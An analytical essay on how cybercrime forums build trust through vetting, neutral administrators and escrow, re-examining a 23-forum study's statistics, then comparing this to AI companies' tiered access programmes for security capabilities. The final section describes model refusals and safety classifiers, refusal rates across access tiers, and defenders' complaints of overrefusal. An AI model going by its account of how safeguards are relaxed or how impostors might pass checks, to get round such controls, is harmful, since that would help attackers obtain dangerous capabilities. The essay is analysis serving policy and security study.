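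A forum's database can leak without an impostor getting through the admission process. A rival can steal it by hacking the site, or a genuine member with a grudge can copy it. Secrecy that depends on every member is fragile. If each of 300 members independently had a 1% chance of leaking the forum's contents, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would.

DarkMarket is much clearer evidence. Once the FBI agent Mularski became an administrator there, he was supposed to help the forum vet other people. DarkMarket had replaced ShadowCrew, a marketplace where the US Secret Service had run an informant, so its members had good reason to expect a similar operation.

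An agent like Mularski has advantages over an ordinary applicant. His employer pays him whether or not he makes money on the forum, so he can wait for months and pay fees. He can also keep a clean record more easily than someone tempted to steal, because he is there to collect evidence. The police may also value access to a major forum far more than any criminal does.

Adding levels of membership helps less than it seems to, because someone with the time, money and knowledge to pass the first check will probably pass the others too. Three checks that each stop 90% of impostors would let only one in 1,000 through if their results were independent, but the real figure could be closer to one in ten. More levels help most when they test different things.

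Even impostors with modest means can get past some entry checks. Campobasso and colleagues had an invitation to Forum 9. They got into another forum by answering questions about their technical knowledge and motives, though they gave only vague answers about commercial opportunities. They paid to register on two more. They gave up on an upgrade at Forum 11 because the $147 price was above the limit they had set themselves, and writing the required 100 posts would have meant taking part in the community.

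This suggests that the hardest entry requirement for an outsider to meet is one that demands conduct their employer forbids. University ethics boards restrict what researchers may do, and police forces have rules about officers committing crimes. A criminal posing as a legitimate customer of an AI company has no such employer, and the behaviour needed to look legitimate is mostly lawful, so in this respect the company has a harder job than a forum does. In both settings, one good account is enough for the outsider, whether that is an undercover officer or someone seeking a dangerous capability.

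### Retreat to smaller groups

In Lusthaus's view, the DarkMarket operation's damage to trust mattered more than the arrests that followed. If an administrator could be an FBI agent, members could no longer trust someone because of a high rank. Many experienced criminals gave up some of the benefits of a large market and moved to smaller, more tightly knit networks, where they could rely on people they knew.

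Something similar happened at XSS in July 2025, when police arrested an administrator and seized the forum's main public address. Another administrator kept a version of the site online. XSS had procedures for vetting its members, but its moderators had no reliable way to verify who this administrator was, and some suspected that the police were in control. Those moderators left and founded a new forum, DamageLib.

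Lusthaus divides the underground into four layers. Open forums are the most visible. Below them are closed, vetted forums such as Darkode, and then small private groups that communicate by direct message. The deepest layer is offline, where criminals work together in person. Forums can have thousands of members, chat groups perhaps a few dozen, and a criminal firm sometimes fewer than ten.

The layers differ in how people control access and punish cheats, but the work in a more restricted layer isn't always more harmful. Large forums need written rules because most members are strangers. A small group can watch its members closely and often manages with unwritten rules. Offline, partners usually know each other's real identities and can threaten violence, so they need deposits, ranks and reputation scores much less. The most closely guarded groups therefore depend on knowing who their members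 are.

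## Administrators who judge but do not trade

Ten people who know each other can settle their own disputes, but a forum with 50,000 members needs someone to decide whether a vendor cheated a buyer, and someone to hold the money when the buyer won't pay first and the vendor won't deliver first. Administrators often do both, which only works if members think they are fair.

### Why a trading administrator is a problem

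Suppose an administrator sells a password-stealing program, and a newcomer with a better one applies for seller status. If the newcomer would take $2,000 a month of the administrator's sales, the administrator has a good reason to refuse. Campobasso and colleagues point out this conflict of interest and add that such an administrator can display their own goods more prominently than anyone else's.

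An administrator who also sells has an even greater conflict of interest in disputes. If a buyer complains about the administrator's program, the administrator is judging their own case. If someone complains about a rival, the administrator can remove a competitor by banning them on thin evidence. Good vendors have little reason to stay on such a site. In the 23-forum comparison, a neutral mediator was the only feature clearly associated on its own with signs of real trade.

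An administrator who sells nothing can make a living from commissions on other people's sales. If the newcomer sells $20,000 a month, all of it through the administrator's escrow at a 4% commission, approving the application earns the administrator $800 a month. The administrator with a competing product would take a net loss of $1,200 from the same approval.

Recorded Future's *Forums, Marketplaces, and Shops Remain Essential Venues for the Criminal Economy* (2020) describes other sources of income, such as entry fees of $50 to $1,000 at the more reputable closed forums, banner advertisements, and paid messages sent to everyone on a forum's chat server. Buyers tend to see vendors who advertise as less likely to cheat, because those vendors have put money into their presence on the forum. Administrators need the income to pay for hosting that tolerates crime and for protection against attacks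 by rival sites.

This arrangement reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. An administrator may hesitate to ban a vendor who buys a banner ad every month, even if the complaints are convincing. An AI company that both sells access and decides who qualifies for it also has a conflict of interest.

### From complaint to ruling

A buyer who has paid and received nothing usually opens a thread in the forum's arbitration section. The buyer names the vendor and has to prove the accusation, mostly with chat logs or screenshots. The vendor then replies with their own evidence.

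A former Ukrainian law enforcement agent described the next steps to Lusthaus. If the dispute is about malicious software, one side may give the arbiter access to the software's control panel, so the arbiter can test whether the software works. Other members add what they know about either party. The arbiter then decides and usually expels whoever was at fault, though some disputes end in a refund or a new agreement instead. News that somebody is a ripper often spreads to other forums, so an expelled trader may need a new nickname everywhere.

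According to the same former agent, arbiters in the Russian-speaking underground are often independent specialists used by several forums. On English-language forums, administrators commonly judge disputes themselves. The Russian-speaking arrangement seems better in theory, because an outside arbiter has less to gain from any one forum's sales and can build a reputation that doesn't depend on that forum.

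But the contrast is less sharp than this. Two Russian-language forums, Exploit and XSS, and the English-language BreachForums all had arbitration rooms when the security company Sophos studied scams on them, according to Manila Bulletin's *Cybercriminals scam each other out of millions of dollars* (2022). Matt Wixey, a researcher at Sophos, said in The Record's *On hacking forums, even the scammers aren't safe* that on such forums "the moderator's word is final". Lusthaus spoke to the former agent in 2015, and practice may have changed since, or it may always have varied between forums.

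Wixey also suggested that forums don't let members vote on disputes because a vote would be open to all sorts of influence. People try to manipulate the existing system too. Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 2* describes an XSS user who staged a trade between two of their own accounts and then opened an arbitration case about it, possibly hoping the forum would pay compensation. An administrator noticed and banned the user.

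Sophos' *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 1* adds up $2,538,945 in reported losses on the three forums, over a period of 12 months according to The Record. Some victims complained about losing $2, and a few about losing six-figure sums. The total excludes reports that gave no amount and losses that victims never reported.

### What happened to complaints on Darkode

The best evidence on how well this works is 160 complaints from Darkode's "Scammers" section, covering about four years up to March 2013. *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks* (Dupont and Lusthaus, 2021) examines what the complaints were about and how they ended.

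Two administrators had set out the rules in a post at the top of the section. Members were to talk to the vendor first about delays or poor quality, and to accuse someone only if they could show that the person had taken their money and stopped replying. The post also included a complaint that members had been calling people scammers whom its author had known to be legitimate for more than three years. The complaint may well have been true, but it means that at least one judge had made up their mind about some defendants in advance.

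At least 57.6% of the complaints were about sellers and only 7.5% about buyers, probably because buyers often had to pay first. The most common accusation, in 35 cases, was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. Among the 74 disputes that mentioned a sum, the median loss was $300 and the largest was $18,000.

A median of $300 is surprisingly low for a forum with Darkode's reputation. One of its members, Paunch, reportedly made $50,000 a month there and on other forums. Lusthaus thinks the most likely explanation is that only a few people earned that much, even on a leading forum. They may also have been better at avoiding cheats.

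Administrators took part in 76.9% of the disputes, but often they only gave an opinion. They acted as judges or mediators in a little under half of the disputes they joined, or about 37% of all disputes. About 58% of disputes got little or no help from administrators. Dupont and Lusthaus calculate 68.6% from the same data, but they add percentages of different totals.

| Outcome | Share of the 160 disputes |
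|---|---|
| Accused banned | 12.5% |
| Accused made to repay | 9.4% |
| Accused suspended | 1.2% |
| No clear outcome | 76.9% |

One of the disputes ended without a ruling. A member complained that a trader had failed to refund him, and another member said the same trader owed him money for 30,000 hacked computers. An administrator put the trader on a list of people with a bad reputation. The trader replied that he had completed many deals without complaint and was late only because of unusual circumstances. The first member seemed to accept this, and closed the thread by telling him to hurry up.

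There are some innocent explanations for the 76.9% of disputes with no clear outcome. Darkode didn't formally acquit anyone, so a false complaint that led to no action counts as having no clear outcome. Some people may have settled privately. People also used the section to post warnings, which don't need a ruling, but leaving out the 24 general warnings only raises the share of disputes with a clear outcome from about 23% to 24%. Even among the 35 complaints about sellers who took the money and delivered nothing, 25 had no clear outcome.

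On Darkode, formal punishment was fairly unlikely even after a victim complained in public, so a cheat had more to fear from a damaged reputation. Dupont and Lusthaus compare this to the medieval Champagne fairs, where private judges had little power over merchants from distant towns but kept records of their conduct. Other merchants could consult a judge before making a deal. A thread full of chat logs can also warn traders about a cheat, even without a verdict, provided the cheat keeps the same name. One person on Darkode drew six complaints under five names, although members often recognized people who returned under a new one.

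Dupont and Lusthaus see the number of disputes as a sign that Darkode's vetting let in a lot of scammers. This is rather weak evidence against the vetting, because many of the accused were guests, who could use the marketplace before the forum admitted them as members.

Darkode is also a poor test of neutral administration, because its administrators traded. They filed 13.2% of the complaints, mostly about their own deals. Only one complaint was against an administrator, perhaps because members were reluctant to accuse the people who judged complaints.

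### Escrow and its ceiling

Escrow is meant to reduce disputes. A former cybercriminal from North America gave Lusthaus the example of someone buying a database of stolen card data for $30,000. The buyer sends the money to an administrator or another trusted member, often called a guarantor, who takes a fee and passes the rest to the seller once the buyer has the data. Fees are usually around 3% to 5%, though some forums offer the service free.

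Criminals offer escrow for wages as well as goods. Jeannot and colleagues found people on exploit.in trying to hire full-time developers, at $5,000 to $15,000 a month, to disguise malicious software. Some offered to put the first month's pay in escrow. Darkode had no official escrow service. Any member could offer to act as guarantor, but larger sums tended to go to senior figures such as the administrators Mafi and Fubar.

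This moves the problem of trust from the seller to the guarantor. With a 5% fee, the guarantor in the $30,000 deal earns $1,500 by being honest and $30,000 by stealing, a difference of $28,500. To make up that difference in fees, the guarantor needs to expect another $570,000 of escrow business. In general, at 5% a guarantor does better by staying honest only if

value of future escrow deals > 19 × sum held now.

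At 3% the multiple is about 32. This assumes that a theft would end the guarantor's career but have no other consequences.

The condition is easy enough to meet for ordinary deals. Guarantors have often spent many years building a reputation, and a Ukrainian security professional told Lusthaus that a theft by one of them would be very rare, like a "nuclear explosion". Scammers sometimes pose as guarantors, but that is a separate problem.

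The condition cannot realistically be met for very large deals. If the alleged government spyware offered in July 2022 had sold for $50 million, a guarantor charging 5% would have needed to expect $950 million of future business to meet it. So the forum member who thought any guarantor would be tempted seems to have been right.

The deposit members wanted from the seller was only 1% or 2% of that price. It would have shown that the seller was serious and had money, but it would not have come close to covering the buyer's loss. The seller posted screenshots of a manual and a price quotation from the spyware company, but these did not convince people. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* describes what is probably the same offer, made on XSS by a new and untested member, so buyers had no reputation to judge by.

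On the forum that banned them, the seller had proposed that the buyer pay part of the price directly and put only the rest in escrow. This would have left less money for the guarantor to steal, but the buyer would have had no protection for the direct payment. A forum's methods for creating trust seem to work only for deals up to a certain size, and a product that could do great damage may well cost more than that.

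### Exit scams

An exit scam happens when the operators of a market shut it down without warning and keep the money they are holding. Recorded Future says exit scams are common on darknet markets, which are automated sites that mainly sell drugs. Nearly all of these markets require buyers to use the market's own escrow system, so the operators control everybody's money at once. If 20,000 buyers each have a $100 order in progress, the operators are holding $2 million. Lusthaus mentions a case in which operators took $12 million.

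Lusthaus thinks escrow is more reliable on cybercrime forums than on drug markets. One likely reason is that guarantors on forums are usually optional and handle deals one by one, so there is less to steal at any one time. Campobasso and colleagues argue that regular income from fees and advertising also gives an administrator a reason to keep the forum running, but that reason disappears if the administrator expects to be arrested soon or wants to retire.

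### The XSS arrest

In July 2025, police arrested a 38-year-old man living in Kyiv on suspicion of running XSS, a forum with more than 50,000 members. He allegedly played almost exactly the role of the neutral administrator. According to Europol, he acted as a trusted third party who arbitrated disputes between criminals and guaranteed the security of their transactions (Krebs on Security, 2025).

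Running XSS seems to have paid its administrator well. The Hacker News' *Europol Arrests XSS Forum Admin in Kyiv* (2025) reports an estimated €7 million ($8.24 million) in profits from advertising and facilitation fees. heise online's *Cybercrime hotspot XSS* also attributes the money to commissions and advertising. The figure comes from messages that investigators intercepted, according to CyberScoop, and it may include income from a private messaging service that he allegedly ran for criminals. These are accusations, and nobody has published a breakdown. If half of the money was commission at 5%, he would have handled about €70 million of XSS members' money.

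None of this income depended on his selling stolen data or malicious software himself. He could be fair to buyers and sellers and still earn more whenever they did more business, at the expense of the people they stole from. By this estimate, a guarantor who ran off with the $50 million from the spyware offer would have made about six times as much as this man allegedly earned from all his fees and advertising.

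The arrest also showed how much members had entrusted to one person. When XSS reopened at a new address, members' account balances had dropped to zero, and the new administrator asked them to pay a deposit to register again. The administrator said the changes would help rebuild trust, but most old members kept their distance. One user wrote on Exploit that "the myth of the 'trusted person' is shattered," and many members assumed that the police now had years of their private messages.

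## Evidence from 23 forums

Most of the evidence so far comes from one or two forums at a time, and a forum can do well for reasons unrelated to its rules. Campobasso and colleagues compared 23 forums to find out whether serious criminals tend to do business on forums that vet sellers, restrict access and keep administrators out of the trade.

### Using arrests to find working forums

The researchers spent two years infiltrating and monitoring criminal forums, most of which they found through mentions on forums they already knew. They used earlier research and their own visits to list 28 features that might help trade, such as a registration fee, an escrow service or a working dispute section. Between October 2022 and February 2023, they recorded each feature as present, absent or unknown on each forum. Four of the forums had already closed, so the researchers relied on saved copies and earlier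 notes for those.

Deciding which forums worked was harder. Nobody has sales records for 23 criminal forums, and a high number of posts may only mean that many beginners are cheating one another, so Campobasso and colleagues used arrests. They took a volunteer-run database of 2,775 cybercrime cases, now offline, and kept the people arrested from 2011 to 2021 whose entries included a nickname. This left 480 people with 836 aliases. A forum counted as "successful" if at least one of these people had visibly traded there in the same goods or services that led to their arrest.

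This measure is clever because police have little reason to pursue somebody whose malware doesn't work, so an arrest is some evidence that the goods were real. The police also made their decisions without knowing about the study. But a forum counted as "unsuccessful" if the researchers found no such seller on it, and trade there may still have succeeded.

### The Grandhost matches

The vendor Grandhost is an example of how the matching worked. The Department of Justice's *Thirty-Six Defendants Indicted for Alleged Roles in Transnational Criminal Organization* lists a Ukrainian man with this alias among those charged over Infraud, a forum for stolen card data. Prosecutors accused him of supplying bulletproof hosting, which means running websites for criminals and ignoring complaints about them.

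Campobasso and colleagues found accounts called Grandhost on six of their forums. The one on Forum 7 had no activity, so it didn't count. On Forums 5 and 13, Grandhost had discussed bulletproof hosting with other members but showed no sign of selling it, and the researchers recorded these as inconclusive matches. On Forums 3, 4 and 9, Grandhost had advertised a "Bulletproof Hosting Service". The first advertisements dated from February 2010, and Grandhost kept updating them until February 2016. Someone left positive feedback on Forum 9 in July 2017, three months before the indictment. The name, service and dates fitted, so this one seller produced three clear matches.

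Unlike Forums 3 and 9, Forum 4 restricted neither registration nor access to any section. All three had a neutral mediator for disputes.

Campobasso and colleagues often describe the people in the database as convicted, but in this example they cite only an indictment, and the Department of Justice stresses in its announcement that the charges are allegations. The measure is therefore closer to whether the authorities took someone seriously than to proven guilt, which seems good enough for the purpose.

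The researchers matched names strictly, ignoring a Forum 4 user called "† Voland †" because the alias in the database was "Voland". Only 25 of the 836 aliases (3%) produced a clear match. Some of these appeared on several forums, for a total of 32 clear matches. Another 113 matches were inconclusive. Nine of the 23 forums had at least one clear match.

### What the successful forums had in common

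The researchers sorted the features into overlapping groups. The one most relevant to vetting covers how a forum chooses and disciplines its sellers. It has eight features:

- sections that require approval or an invitation
- sections that require payment
- registration that requires approval or an invitation
- registration that requires payment
- bans for scammers
- verification of sellers
- a fee for seller status
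- a recurring fee for seller status

Successful forums had 46% of these features and the others had 31% (p = 0.032). If the features had nothing to do with success, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time, so the result is some evidence that something other than luck is involved.

Of the features the researchers tested individually, only the neutral mediator stood out (p = 0.017). They mostly reported percentages for the others. Campobasso's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale*, includes the same study and gives the forum-by-forum entries behind these percentages. From these entries, one can count the forums and calculate a p-value for each feature.

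| Feature | Successful forums | Other forums | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator | 6 of 9 | 2 of 14 | 0.017 |
| Paid registration | 3 of 9 | 1 of 14 | 0.15 |
| Sections open by approval or invitation | 4 of 8 | 3 of 14 | 0.18 |
| Paid seller status | 6 of 7 | 6 of 11 | 0.20 |
| Seller verification | 3 of 9 | 2 of 12 | 0.35 |
| Paid sections | 4 of 8 | 7 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Verification of ordinary users | 1 of 9 | 2 of 13 | 0.81 |

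The totals vary because the researchers couldn't always tell whether a forum had a feature.

### Reworking the vetting figures

The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test. For example, four of the 23 forums charged for registration, and three of those four were successful. If the fee had nothing to do with success, the four forums that charged would be a random selection from the 23. There are 8,855 ways to select four forums from 23. In 1,176 of them, exactly three come from the nine successful forums, and in another 126 all four do. Chance alone would therefore produce at least three successful forums in 1,302 of 8,855 cases, or about 15% of the time.

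The evidence for seller verification is weaker. Five of the 21 forums with a known answer verified sellers, and three of those five were successful. If verification were unrelated to success, at least three of the five would be successful about 35% of the time (7,182 of the 20,349 ways to choose five forums from 21). Verification was present in three of the nine successful forums (33%) and two of the 12 unsuccessful ones (17%), so the difference between the rates rests on very few forums.

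Campobasso and colleagues write in their summary that forums that verify their sellers are more likely to be credible sources of threat. The difference is in the direction they claim, but the figure for verification alone is weak evidence. The sample is also too small for the result to count as evidence against verification. If the true rates were 33% and 17%, a study would need roughly 80 forums that verify sellers and 80 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

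The p-value of 0.032 for the whole group of seller features comes from Fisher's test on pooled totals. Eight features on 23 forums make 184 entries, of which 169 are known. The features were present in 30 of the 65 known entries for successful forums and 32 of the 104 for the others. The test treats the 169 entries as independent, but entries for the same forum tend to go together, because an administrator who charges for seller status may well charge for other things too.

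A fairer method is to compare the share of the eight features that each forum had. A rank test on those shares gives a p-value of about 0.15. Four successful forums (2, 3, 5 and 9) had more than 60% of the features, but three others (1, 4 and 8) had a quarter or less. Forum 11 had 62.5% and no clear match.

Five of the eight features in this group aren't really vetting either, since four are payments and one is a punishment. The other three require somebody to judge a person. Successful forums had 31% of those three, and the others had 15%. The difference is again in the expected direction, but there are very few cases.

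### Restricted sections and open registration

The study gives less support to restricting registration than its summary might suggest. Of the nine successful forums, six let anybody register and only three (Forums 5, 7 and 9) restricted registration. At least two of the other fourteen forums also restricted it.

Half of the successful forums had sections open only to approved or invited members, compared with 21% of the others. Paid sections were equally common in both groups, at 50%. Nearly the same share of each group had at least one of these two kinds of restricted section (5 of 8 successful forums and 9 of 14 others), so any difference is in how members got in.

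The last row of the table is the most relevant to the comparison with AI companies, which check customers and not sellers. Only three forums let any member, including buyers, earn a privileged status through manual verification, which is the closest thing in the study to checking a customer. Successful forums were no more likely to do this. Three cases provide very little evidence about whether such checks work, but they were rare on the forums that serious sellers used.

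### How solid is the neutral mediator result?

The neutral mediator result is more robust. Forum 18 was too large for the researchers to check whether its administrators traded, so they assumed the administrators didn't. Because the forum was unsuccessful, this weakened their finding. Without the assumption, the p-value would fall from 0.017 to 0.005.

Having a neutral mediator seems to be linked to a forum's success even after accounting for whether it had a dispute system, which a forum needs in order to have a neutral mediator. Among the fifteen forums with a working dispute system, six of the seven successful ones had a neutral mediator, compared with two of the eight others.

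Caution is still warranted because the p-value is sensitive to how individual forums are classified. The researchers counted a mediator as neutral when they found no evidence of trading, but a discreet administrator could have traded unnoticed. If they were wrong about just one of the six successful forums, the p-value would rise to about 0.05. Grandhost also discussed hosting on Forum 13, which had no neutral mediator. If the researchers had found a single advertisement there, Forum 13 would have counted as successful and the p-value would have been 0.037.

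Campobasso and colleagues also ran many tests and accepted any p-value below 0.1. If none of the roughly 25 usable features mattered, there could still be up to a one in three chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.017 by luck. They had good reasons to expect neutrality to matter before they looked, so luck is a less likely explanation, but they had equally good reasons to expect seller verification to matter. Their description of the tests as "merely a guide to drive the discussion" is about right.

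### Are successful forums alike?

The researchers also measured how similar the forums were. For each pair, they divided the number of features that both forums had by the number that at least one had. Two forums with ten features each, eight of them shared, have twelve between them, so their similarity is 8/12, or 67%. By this measure, successful forums resembled each other more than unsuccessful forums did (p = 0.016). They also resembled each other much more than they resembled unsuccessful forums (p < 0.0001). Campobasso and colleagues take this as a sign that serious sellers look for a certain combination of features.

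These p-values are probably too small. Nine forums make 36 pairs, and one unusual forum affects all eight pairs it appears in. The measure also ignores features that both forums lack, so a forum with very few features scores as dissimilar to almost every other forum. Forum 21 had only three of the features, so it could not score as very similar to a forum with fifteen, even if both designs were sensible.

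Two successful forums didn't fit the pattern. Forum 8 had one match and little activity from its administrators. Forum 7 is harder to dismiss, because it was one of three forums that together supplied about 60% of the clear matches. It charged for registration and seller status and offered escrow, but the researchers found no seller verification, no working dispute system, no neutral mediator and no evidence that it banned scammers. They suggest treating it as an outlier that was best known in the mid to late 2010s and has declined since. Even if that is right, one of the busiest forums for sellers who were later arrested had hardly any of the rules that are supposed to attract them.

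### Age, arrests and the direction of cause

Forum 7 also shows a problem with timing. The researchers recorded what each forum looked like in 2022 and 2023, but the sellers had chosen their forums years earlier. Grandhost chose Forums 3 and 9 at least twelve years before the researchers collected their data. Administrators can change the rules at any time, as XSS's did within days of the Colonial Pipeline attack. Campobasso and colleagues acknowledge this and present their framework as a way to assess forums' current state.

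A forum's age could explain much of the result. The median successful forum dates from 2009 and the median unsuccessful one from 2016. The database covers arrests from 2011 to 2021, so an older forum had more years in which one of its sellers could get caught. Six of the nine successful forums existed before 2011, compared with three of the fourteen others. The same Fisher test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference, which is clearer than the difference for any single vetting feature.

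Campobasso and colleagues offer another explanation, that the successful forums lasted because they had solved the problem of trust. They think differences in age are unlikely to have biased the result, since all but two of the forums had at least an inconclusive match. The matches show that people with the right nicknames visited nearly all the forums, but not that they had equal time to build up a business on each one.

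The study also counts a forum as successful only if some of its sellers were arrested. A forum that was extremely good at keeping out the police might therefore count as unsuccessful, while one with an undercover agent among its administrators could easily score well. This means the study can't separate how well vetting keeps out cheats, which raises a forum's score, from how well it keeps out the police, which lowers it.

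The evidence also depends on which crimes the police choose to pursue. The cases came from the US Department of Justice, Europol and the media, so sellers who interested the American authorities are probably overrepresented. Forum 11 had a neutral mediator, clear trading rules and restricted sections, but its members dealt largely in web traffic, proxies and search engine fraud, which may seldom lead to arrests. Many of the names can also come from a single investigation. Five of nine people whose profiles Forum 2 had hidden belonged to Infraud, and people who used one forum together may well have used others together.

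On five forums, administrators seemed to have deleted the posts of a total of 18 accounts with names from the database, and the researchers had to record these accounts as no match. That is a lot compared with the 32 clear matches, but four of the five forums were already in the successful group, so the missing posts could have changed the classification of only one.

Even if the association is real, sellers with valuable goods may settle on a forum first and then demand deposits, bans and fair judges, rather than being attracted by strict rules. Something like this happened on Forum 3, where members demanded a large deposit for the supposed government spyware, although the forum's rules did not call for it. A forum with prosperous sellers can also earn enough from fees and advertising that its administrators don't need to trade.

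To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow forums over time and see whether the sellers change after the rules do. It would also help to know who was turned away, but Campobasso and colleagues looked for sellers who had already got in, so they have no data on the cheats or beginners that a check might have stopped. They can show only where a few dozen sellers chose to trade, and those sellers used open forums as well as closed ones.

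### Later research

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a new set of forums. The nearest thing to independent support is an exploration of 13 underground markets earlier in Campobasso's dissertation, which also drew on industry reports and previous research and found some indication that more closed markets offered more mature attack tools. This is useful because it looks at the goods rather than arrests, but it was preliminary and by the same researcher.

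Later research has mostly studied Telegram, a messaging app where criminals trade through groups and channels that are easy to join. In *Where is Dmitry going?*, Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues (2024) looked for the forum mechanisms in 543 of these groups and channels, most of them Russian-speaking. They found only a small fraction of the mechanisms, and those appeared rarely. They suspect that strangers can use Telegram to trade low-value goods, such as stolen data, but not new malware or criminal infrastructure.

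If this is right, it supports the idea that serious trade needs rules. But Allodi and colleagues inferred the low value of the trade partly from the missing mechanisms, so it is a somewhat circular test of that idea. They also examined 500 forum advertisements that linked to Telegram and found that vendors used it to talk to customers, post proof of their work and deliver services automatically. A vendor can therefore earn trust on a forum and do business on Telegram, so a Telegram channel may not need many mechanisms of its own.

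In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues took this further with more than 1.1 million messages from 167 communities. They simulated 10,000 visitors, each of whom read recent messages in three to five communities, to estimate how often a newcomer would see a sign of trustworthiness, such as proof of delivery or another member's endorsement. The frequency varied a lot with the kind of goods and the date. They say they couldn't verify whether the signs were true or led to sales, so their results can't confirm or contradict the forum study.

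Some criminal trade evidently does well on Telegram even though it has few of the 28 features. Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues, in *Stayin' Alive*, describe it as a popular alternative to forums for stolen data. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examines advertisements there for criminal infrastructure, including the kind of hosting that Grandhost sold. The advertisements don't show that sales took place, but they do show that sellers of more technical services are looking for customers on Telegram.

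A forum's importance could also be measured without relying on arrests. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, used a language model to sort the opening posts of about 121,000 threads from the leaked Nulled database. A quarter of the posts were openly about crime, and more than a third of the users who started threads had written at least one such post. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest comparing forums this way to decide which deserve closer attention.

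This would work for forums whose members have never been arrested, and it could cover far more than 23 forums. It has its own bias, though. Experienced criminals have good reason to say little in public, so a forum full of them might look more innocent than one full of beginners who boast.

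## How tiered access to frontier models works

In February 2026 OpenAI began giving users who had passed a check more help with computer security than it gives the public. By the autumn Anthropic and Google were running similar programmes. All three companies sort capabilities by how much harm each capability could do, which forum administrators rarely seem to do.

A company can restrict a capability by holding back a whole model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, only selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, could use the model, and only for defence. A company can also offer a model widely but have it refuse fewer requests from people who have passed a check, and current programmes use both approaches.

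### Two places where a request can fail

Developers train a model to refuse some tasks. They also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and can block a suspicious one before the model finishes its answer. Developers can relax either safeguard, or both, for users in a given access tier.

Both layers hinder honest work. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked while using Claude for security work. The error message linked to Anthropic's verification form, and Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later.

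Figures from OpenAI show how differently the two layers behave. The lower tier of its programme, Blue, removed the classifiers from the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher tier, Red, gives access to models trained specially for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model responded to a set of advanced requests compiled by OpenAI, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access responded to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, responded to 95.0%.

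A tester who sent 200 such requests would therefore get about three answers from the public version, four with Blue access and 190 with Red. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the model's own training still stopped nearly everything. OpenAI chose requests that go beyond the defensive work Blue is for, so these results don't make Blue useless. But the programme's big increase in access comes between Blue and Red.

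One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Such a tool could be useful to someone testing the security of a company's laptops or to someone stealing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused it with or without the classifiers.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as a pilot. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company acknowledged that restrictions on dual-use requests had hindered people with good intentions. Individuals could verify their identity with a photo of a government-issued document, which the identity-checking company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Researchers who needed a more permissive model had to ask to join an invitation-only group.

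In April OpenAI added more tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions that could, for example, analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains the company's use of KYC checks. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted "clear, objective criteria" that it could increasingly automate.

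By June OpenAI offered three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for offensive testing. In August it reorganised these as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

The programme has since become stricter for the most capable models. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public can use Astra with standard safeguards. Blue users mostly get the same safeguards on Astra, and always do on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. To get fewer refusals, they have to choose another model, such as GPT-6 Sol, or belong to an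 organisation with Red approval. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, first to a small group of Red customers, and planned to extend it to all of them over the following weeks. At the end of November, organisations still needed separate approval to use it. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new.

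This is hard to reconcile with the principle of objective criteria that OpenAI announced in April. Whether a passport is valid can be checked objectively, but OpenAI now also weighs risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last test requires judgement and favours large security companies over competent applicants who are unknown. Perhaps objective criteria were realistic only for the lower tiers, where a mistake does less harm.

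### Getting and keeping Daybreak access

With a few exceptions, individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, live in a region where Daybreak is available and pass an identity check. Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they want to use the models. Red is open only to organisations, and signing a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

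Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. OpenAI first announced this requirement for 1 September 2026 and later gave existing users until 1 October. The key's secret code must be impossible to copy to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. A thief who steals only the password can't sign in. The key also makes selling an account a little less convenient, although the owner could hand over the key with it.

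After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and in newer versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users have to turn it on before making a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from an approved network address. These settings limit the damage a stolen account or careless user can do, but OpenAI can't use them to judge whether the original applicant was honest.

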